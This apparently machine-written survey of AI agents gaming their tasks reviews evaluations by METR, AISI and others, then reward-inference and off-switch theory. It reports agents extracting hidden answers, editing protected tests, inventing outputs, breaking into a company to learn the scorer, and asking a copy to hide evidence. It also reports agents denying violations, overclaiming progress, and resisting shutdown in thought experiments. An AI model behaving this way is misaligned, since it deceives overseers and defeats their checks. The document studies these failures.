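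GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code containing details of the expected answer. As a result, METR's estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
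| count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the evaluator excludes the four cheating runs, the rate is three out of six, or 50%. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the three treatments give very different time horizons.

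None of the three ways of scoring attempts in which the model cheated shows whether it could have done the work honestly, which is what the evaluator wants to know. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks. METR does not treat any of the three resulting numbers as a robust measurement, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond competing models.

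The lowest figure also assumes that METR detected all the cheating, since any it missed counts as honest success and makes the horizon look longer. When Zhong and colleagues tested language models as automatic monitors, the models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger software projects.

### Performance targets against stated limits

In programming tasks, the forbidden act is often a change to a file that nobody will use again. The sales setting of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues is closer to what a business might face, because it involves a conflict between a target and a limit. On the last day of the quarter, the model reads its emails and logs confirmed sales, but there are too few valid sales to reach its quota. It can reach the quota by, for example, claiming a colleague's sale or accepting a discount that is too high.

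This was among the three settings with the highest average gaming rates. When the researchers told the models not to use these tricks, the rate fell almost to zero. Naming a failure state can thus be very effective, but the researchers knew which tricks were available, and they point out that a designer in an ordinary workplace would not know them all.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found conflicts of this kind in its own cybersecurity evaluations, which it described in July 2026. The model has to find a hidden string of text in a simulated computer system and stay within set rules while it searches. AISI counts any action outside the scope of the task as cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs in which each model did this, out of 475 runs per model:

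| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be chance. The difference between the first and last rows is probably real.

OpenAI reports that AISI told it on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another developer had exceeded the scope of a later evaluation, which started on 25 July. AISI identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving the other developer's models. An account by AISI, apparently of the same evaluation, counts 122 runs of seven models. The share of runs that exceeded the scope can't be calculated from these figures, because one run could include several events. AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters,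 so the conditions differed from those of ordinary use.

In a more serious incident earlier that month, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation published by METR in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation scored their answers. Breaking into a company was not part of the intended task, but learning about the scorer could help an agent pass the assigned one.

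### When the agent knows that the task is impossible

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026), prompted by the Hugging Face incident, studies what agents do when they have no permitted way to finish a task. The experiment tested three recent models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) on seven conflicting SWE-bench tasks from ImpossibleBench. Each task had a real fault to repair and a test that no correct repair could pass. The agents were not allowed to change the test files.

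Zhang varied the rest of the information. Some agents learned that another agent had changed the tests and had either received no penalty or had the change reversed as a violation. Others received a false message that someone in charge had authorised the change. Zhang also varied the instructions and tools, and recorded every change to a protected test, even if the agent later undid it.

| Model | Runs without the false permission | Runs with a protected edit | Runs with the false permission | Runs with a protected edit |
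|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40 | 0 | 14 | 1 |

No model broke the rule after news that another agent had done so. All three violations followed the false permission, even though the higher-ranking instructions still prohibited the edit. GPT-5.6 Sol made both of its edits when its tools made editing easy. It made none in seven comparable runs with more restricted tools, but with samples this small the difference could easily be chance.

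The models also ended their runs differently. Under Zhang's own instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 reported the problem to a human in every run. Under instructions adapted from ImpossibleBench, which told it to stop at a faulty test, it usually stopped without reporting the problem. It never reported the problem in the 14 runs that included no news about another agent. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely reported it under either set of instructions. An assigner who wants to hear about a faulty task may therefore need to tell the agent to report it as well as to stop.

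In a second experiment, teams of three agents shared a message board. Teams with one agent of each model identified the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, and teams of three GPT-5.6 Sol agents did so in 14 of 21. The agents usually checked each other's claims before acting on them.

These results look much better than those of Zhong and colleagues, but the two experiments measure different things. Zhang told every agent at the start that the tests contradicted each other and could not pass, so the agents did not have to discover this. The main count also covers only changes to the protected tests, so it would exclude an agent that left the tests alone and wrote code to fool them, as OpenAI's earlier models often did. With seven tasks and as few as two valid runs in some conditions, the study gives little information about rare behaviour.

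### Misreading the task or ignoring it

An agent that games its task may have misunderstood what the designer wanted, or may have understood it and acted otherwise. In the first case, the agent is wrong about which histories the designer would accept. In the second, it can tell, but chooses one that passes the test and that the designer would reject. Clearer instructions help in the first case but may do nothing in the second.

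Some of the behaviour is hard to explain as misreading. An agent told in capital letters not to modify the tests has little reason to think that the user wants them modified. In the data-entry setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the article it had to summarise was missing, read the program that would check its work, then invented a summary in the right format. An agent that thought it had done what the user asked would also have little reason to hide its actions, yet METR says that incidents reported by OpenAI included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

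The effect of instructions supports the other view. GPT-5's cheating rate on the short problems fell from over 85% to 1% once the prompt included instructions for handling a faulty test, which suggests that it mostly followed them. But with the same prompt, o3 still cheated on a third of the tasks. Misreading would also be more likely if the looser prompt had told the agents to pass the tests, but one of the two prompts with rates above 85% did not mention passing them. The agents may have inferred this aim from the feedback they received on every failed test.

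Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed tasks more often at high effort, though the error ranges overlapped for three of them. If carelessness were the cause, more time to think should have reduced the rate. The two Claude models also had high rates when they did not reason at all. But every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming, so neither carelessness nor calculation explains all of it.

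Another approach is to ask the model. In June 2025, METR reported that it asked o3, after it had cheated on a task, whether its approach matched the user's intentions, and o3 answered no in all ten attempts. AISI had less success with newer models, which it says did not reliably report their cheating when asked and often had not mentioned it in their written reasoning. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* says that most would not admit to having done anything wrong.

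Interviews like these are weak evidence, whether the model admits a violation or denies one. When o3 condemned its own work, it showed that it could recognise a violation, but it may have noticed this one only when METR's question drew attention to it. A model that denies a violation may have misunderstood the rule or may be hiding what it did. A better test would describe several possible solutions to the model before it starts and ask which the user would accept. If the model rejects a solution and then uses it, it probably didn't misread the task. Half of the runs should omit the question, because asking it might discourage cheating.

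An agent can also behave safely because it has misread its world. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's worlds, the agent should not avoid a square that may switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a very high hidden score because it mistook the square for an object to collect and walked into it. If the same symbol had marked something unpleasant, it might have avoided the square.

Agents can also misjudge their results even when they understand the task. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent repeatedly revise a product and measured each version with simulated users whom the agent could not reach. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but the measured result stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. Adding a separate language model to review the work critically did not solve the problem, as 44% of the rounds it accepted had made things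 worse. The same judge no longer made such errors when success could be checked from the work itself. This was a pilot study by two independent researchers, but it fits the earlier point about sensors that a judge that sees only the agent's account cannot tell whether the world is in the goal substate.

### Whether contrived tests predict ordinary use

ImpossibleBench measures how often an agent cheats when a task's requirements conflict. Most users never give an agent a deliberately impossible task, so the harm in practice also depends on how often such conflicts occur. If 2% of a company's programming tasks contained one and its agent cheated on 54% of those, it would cheat on about 1% of all tasks, which may be tolerable for a website but not for a payroll system.

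Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely wrote that they might be in an evaluation. But a model can notice a test without writing that it has, and for most of the commercial models the researchers could see only part of the reasoning or none of it. They cite a report by Anthropic in which its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved worse after researchers suppressed its signs of suspecting a test. If this is common, models that suspect a test behave better in it than they do in ordinary use.

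An agent may also make the opposite error and take a strange task, such as one with an empty file or an absurd test, as a sign that the usual norms do not apply. In the multiple-choice setting where the prompt reveals that the grader rewards a wrong answer, for instance, a model could reasonably think the task is to give the answer the grader rewards. The researchers accept that some settings may be ambiguous, but note that in most of them at least one model had a low rate, so it was possible to recognise the intended behaviour.

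The strongest evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived tasks comes from tests that researchers did not design to provoke cheating. Agents gamed METR's tests of capability, AISI's tests of cybersecurity skill, and SpecBench, where every task had an honest solution. However, these evaluations are scored automatically and favour long or difficult work. For everyday use, Zhong and colleagues could cite only a complaint from a developer whose assistant had deleted a test file instead of fixing the fault. To measure how often this happens in everyday use, a company would have to inspect a random sample of finished jobs, including the ones that passed.

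### Whether newer models do better

The evidence on whether newer models cheat less is mixed. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, while OpenAI's models showed a smaller improvement. AISI's figures show no clear trend from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR detected its highest rate in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newest models it had tested. Zhang's three recent models almost never edited a protected test, but that version of the experiment included no older models.

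Greater capability can both reduce and increase cheating. A model that programs better can finish more tasks honestly and so has less need to cheat, which fits the smaller gaps of stronger models in SpecBench. It can also find tricks that a weaker model would miss. Training that rewards whatever passes an automatic check also makes cheating more likely, as the comparison of the four pairs of models suggests. A useful comparison would give old and new models the same unchanged tasks, count failed attempts at cheating as well as successful ones, and report how often each model can solve the honest version.

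Even a clear fall in detected cheating would be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR says it could become more concerned if a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Outsiders could not determine whether the model had stopped cheating or was hiding it just by testing the finished version before release. They would also need access to the developer's internal systems.

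## Treating the assigned task as evidence of the intended one

Most of the remedies so far change the task or limit how hard the agent pursues it. Another option is to change how the agent interprets the task. A written goal is evidence of what someone wanted, but it can be incomplete. A robot told to clear the table could infer that its owner didn't mean the half-eaten dinners, because the owner was probably picturing a table after a meal.

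### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this idea to reward functions. A designer usually settles on a reward after checking, in practice or in imagination, that it makes the agent behave well in certain situations. The reward is good evidence of what the designer wants there and poor evidence of what they want anywhere else. The agent therefore works out which true rewards would explain the designer's choice:

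P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

- w is a candidate for the true reward, written as a list of weights, one for each feature of the agent's behaviour, such as steps on grass.
- w̃ is the reward the designer wrote, and M̃ is the training world they had in mind.
- φ̃ lists the average features of an agent that follows w̃ in M̃. The product w·φ̃ is therefore the value of that behaviour if w is the true reward.
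- β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. At 0 the choice is random, and at high values the designer nearly always picks the best reward available.
- Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · w·φ) over all the rewards the designer could have written. Dividing by it gives the probability that a designer who wanted w would have written w̃.
- P(w) is the agent's prior probability for w.

In the paper's example, a designer prepares a robot for dirt and grass, and the robot later encounters lava. Suppose that in the training world the robot can reach its target by crossing either 6 squares of dirt or 4 of grass. The designer writes a reward of −1 for each dirt square and −3 for each grass square, which leaves lava at 0. Suppose also that β is 0.5, that the designer's only alternative was a reward that sends the robot over the grass, and that the robot initially considers three candidates equally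 likely. Two of them differ only on lava, and the third is for contrast.

| Candidate for the true reward | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Chance of writing this reward | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dirt −1, grass −3, lava −10 | −6 | −12 | 0.953 | 50% |
| dirt −1, grass −3, lava +10 | −6 | −12 | 0.953 | 50% |
| dirt −3, grass −1, lava 0 | −18 | −4 | 0.0009 | 0.05% |

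The robot can now be almost certain that the designer prefers dirt to grass, but it has learned nothing about whether lava is good or bad, because either view leads to the same behaviour in a world without lava.

### Planning with an uncertain reward

In the real world, the robot can go straight to the target over two squares of dirt and two of lava, or take a detour over eight squares of dirt. The third candidate is now too unlikely to matter.

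| Route | Reward as written | If lava costs 10 | If lava earns 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| through the lava | −2 | −22 | 18 | −2 | −22 |
| detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that follows the written reward drives through the lava. So does a robot that maximises the average of the candidate rewards, because that average is itself a single reward function, which here gives lava a weight of 0. The robot has to be cautious to make use of its uncertainty, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. They acknowledge that such a robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

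Worst-case planning also requires a common reference point. Subtracting 100 from both routes under the "lava earns 10" candidate doesn't change which route scores higher under that candidate. But the worst cases become −82 for the lava and −108 for the detour, so the robot drives through the lava after all. The researchers therefore measured every candidate's rewards relative to a reference, and the robot's typical behaviour in training worked best as that reference.

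In small grid worlds, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. In a harder test, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 measurements for each square. The method still worked well when the written reward used those measurements directly. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

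### Assistance games

A written reward is only one kind of evidence about the intended task. A household robot can also learn from its owner carrying plates to a particular cupboard, saying "not that one" or reaching for the off switch. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a human and an assistant act in the same world to maximise the same reward, which the human knows and the assistant has to infer. Because they share this objective, the human also has a reason to be informative, for example by putting the first plate away slowly while the robot watches.

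Such games are hard to solve. Earlier work mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* handles about 10⁴⁰⁰ in a building game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version in which human and assistant interact repeatedly. It proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best achievable result in the long run, assuming that two classes of problem are different, as most computer scientists believe.

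### When a question is worth its cost

An assistant that shares its owner's objective has a reason to ask questions, but also a reason not to ask too many, because the owner's time is part of the objective. If the assistant's best guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs L and a question costs c, then asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) · L > c

This assumes that the owner's answer settles the matter. With a question that costs 1:

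| Decision | p | L | Expected loss from guessing | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| which cupboard the plates go in | 0.6 | 4 | 1.6 | yes |
| the same, after watching the owner for a week | 0.95 | 4 | 0.2 | no |
| whether to throw out the papers on the desk | 0.95 | 500 | 25 | yes |

The robot is equally confident in the last two rows but should ask only about the papers. If it could put the papers in a box at a loss of 0.5, it should do that instead of asking, because the value of a question depends on the best action the robot could take without an answer.

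*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses the same reasoning to argue that a robot unsure of its objective has an incentive to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot thinks its plan is worth 10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. Waiting for an owner who will stop the plan if it is bad and allow it otherwise is worth 6 on average, so the robot should wait.

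The robot's incentive to wait shrinks as it becomes more confident. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. If the owner misjudges one plan in ten, waiting is worth only 8.9, so the robot acts without waiting. At 60% confidence, waiting for the same fallible owner is still worth 5.

### When the model of the designer is wrong

These inferences can find the true reward only if it is among the candidates. If the worst candidate in the lava example gave each lava square a reward of −1, driving through the lava would have a worst case of −4, and the cautious robot would do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use rewards that are weighted sums of features, and they note that if the robot recorded terrain only as colour values, probably no such sum would closely approximate the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that there is a prior over true rewards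 and that the agent can approximately update it, but the prior has to give some weight to whatever the designer forgot.

The designer may also not choose the reward the way the formula assumes. Someone who copied a reward from an old project without testing it has provided much less evidence than the robot thinks. The formula treats mistakes as random, but people repeat the same ones. The robot must also know which situations the designer considered. If the designer knew about the lava and left it at 0 because the robot is heatproof, the detour wastes time.

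Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how a mistake of this kind can undermine the off-switch argument. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games.) In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value is correct and advises the robot. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates the −50 as +54.

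A faulty robot always takes the risky action because, whatever it learns from the human, it calculates that the action is worth at least 2. In 5% of games this loses 50. Even with the best possible advice, the average result is about −1.05. Letting the human order a shutdown after the robot has taken the risky action doesn't help either. The robot understands the order and treats it as information, but still calculates that continuing is better.

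Carey then considers several repairs:

- If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that takes the other one. The average result is then 0.9.
- If the robot can reach its goal by a path on which the button doesn't work, a faulty robot takes that path, and the loss returns.
- A large reward for shutting down removes the reason to avoid the button, but working robots then shut down too, and nobody gets anything done.
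- A reward equal to what the robot expects from carrying on works if avoiding the button costs it something. It fails if avoiding the button brings even a tiny gain.

Hadfield-Menell's guarantees hold if the robot's beliefs about the human's reward are correct. Carey replies that people need an off switch most when those beliefs are wrong, so the switch should depend on one small module that people have checked, not on the whole system being free of errors. But such a module is not enough if the robot can plan around it, as the second repair on the list shows.

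### Agents that have learned enough

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an agent may refuse to be switched off even while it is uncertain about the right objective. Suppose an AI system is pursuing one of three possible objectives when it sees its programmers walk towards the off switch, and it infers that the right objective must be one of the other two. A compromise between those two is worth 4 whichever is right. Shutting down is worth 7, because the programmers then pursue the right objective themselves, though less skilfully than the system would. But the system can achieve 10 by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it knows which objective is right, and then pursuing that one.

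One attempted fix is to make the system believe that it cannot learn which objective is right. But the system defers to people only because it believes they act on the right objective, so it can learn the objective by watching them.

Defenders of assistance games reply that if the true objective is among the candidates and the system learns correctly, people would want it to refuse to shut down, since the result is worth 10 to them instead of 7. On this view, the fault lies in a bad prior, not in learning. This is correct, but people want an off switch partly because they can't check the prior. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that is determined to fill the universe with paperclips and uncertain only about people's favourite colour, so it might ask about the colour but never about whether to make paperclips.

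A more practical reply is that nobody will learn all of human preferences soon, so uncertainty could keep systems cautious for a long time. Designers could also inspect what a system has learned before letting it act. Arbital's answer to the first point is that a system that can predict its later conclusions can act on them now. This is a serious problem for a very capable system with a wrong prior, but hardly a problem for a robot that is unsure about cupboards.

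### What language models already know

A language model learns from its training text that robots shouldn't drive into lava and that people mind when their vases break. This helps with the problem of missing hypotheses, since designers no longer have to list every variable a person might care about. But the gap between assigned and intended tasks may not close as models improve.

This conclusion has two problems. First, general knowledge of people doesn't include which cupboard this owner uses or which of two files called "final" is the right one. Second, an agent can know what someone meant and still not act on it. In inverse reward design, the agent plans with the reward it has inferred, but nothing comparable makes a language model act on its understanding of the user. Some models cheat on a task and then correctly report that the user would not have wanted it.

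Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured a milder version of this difference. They gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When given the questions to answer, the models asked for clarification on at most about 5% of the ambiguous ones, and on even fewer when they also received relevant Wikipedia passages.

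The difference is real but probably smaller than it appears from these figures. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that calls everything ambiguous would recognise 100% of the ambiguous ones. The prompt told the models to answer, which discourages clarifying questions. The models Su and Cardie tested are also old by now, the newest being GPT-4.1. *AgentAbstain* (2026) deals with the first problem by using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and hold back on the other, and it succeeds only if it gets both right. In 97 of the pairs, the reason to hold back appears only after the agent has begun to use its tools.

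### How often agents notice a gap

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that search the web and write long reports. The team compared the first and last versions of 203 queries by three junior researchers to see what people leave out. In 176 cases the last version added something, most often a limit on scope, such as a period or place. The other common additions were technical terms and preferences about the answer. The team then removed such details from published test questions and scored the agents' reports against the original questions.

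These are the results for one set of questions, with all three kinds of detail removed:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | −63% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | −65% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | −60% |

On the two other sets, scores fell by 26% to 53%. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because no agent can fully answer a question it hasn't received. An agent that asks a question instead of writing a report presumably scores badly too.

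The share of citations that supported the reports' claims did not fall significantly. One question concerned an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score dropped from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader who checked that report's sources would not have discovered that it answered a different question.

Stating an assumption did not reliably help. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more than reports in which the agent showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the worst gaps, which would explain the difference even if stating an assumption does no harm. A stated assumption also gives the user something to correct, a benefit that a score for a single report can't measure.

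### How much asking helps

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened descriptions of software faults and found that programming agents similarly did not ask for the missing details unless the prompt told them to. Agents required to ask performed up to 74% better than agents that couldn't. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reaching 89% of the performance it achieved with full descriptions. It was also one of only two models that could reliably tell complete descriptions from incomplete ones. Some models asked good questions but ignored the answers. Qwen 3 Coder, for example, would search the code for the file to change even after the user had named it.

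In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead left the choice to the agent. They removed information from longer tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table gives the percentage of tasks that an agent completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Tasks | Model | Attempts with a question | Success without the tool | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| using online tools | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
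| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| repairing software | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

On the online tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained as much as GPT-5.2 with fewer than half as many questions, so GPT-5.2 asked many that it didn't need. On the software tasks, the models that rarely asked gained little or nothing; the largest gain was 4 points, for Gemini 3 Pro, which asked in 12% of attempts. Pu and colleagues deliberately included many tasks that trial agents had always failed without the missing information, so asking would probably help less in ordinary work. Their simulated user also answered at once and never lost patience.

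The models did ask fewer questions when interrupting the user was more disruptive. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to assume that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 and the score rose by 16.7. The other 142 questions added 8.9 points, about one point for every 16 questions. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how valuable the user's time is and how serious a failed task would be.

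People don't always ask either. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people following a partner's building instructions rarely asked about ambiguous wording and usually guessed, even though this could waste work. A wrong guess in that setting usually wastes only a few moves. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that unnecessary questions can waste the user's effort and fill an agent's context with irrelevant answers. An agent that asked about every ambiguity would therefore be worse than one that asked only when the answer could prevent a serious mistake.

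Telling a model to ask does not seem to teach it this judgement. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. The paper proposes training with two rewards. One measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the correct answer. The other teaches the model when to ask, based on whether the query was labelled as ambiguous. Both need examples with known answers and marked gaps, so a model trained this way may still miss the kinds of gap that the labellers missed.
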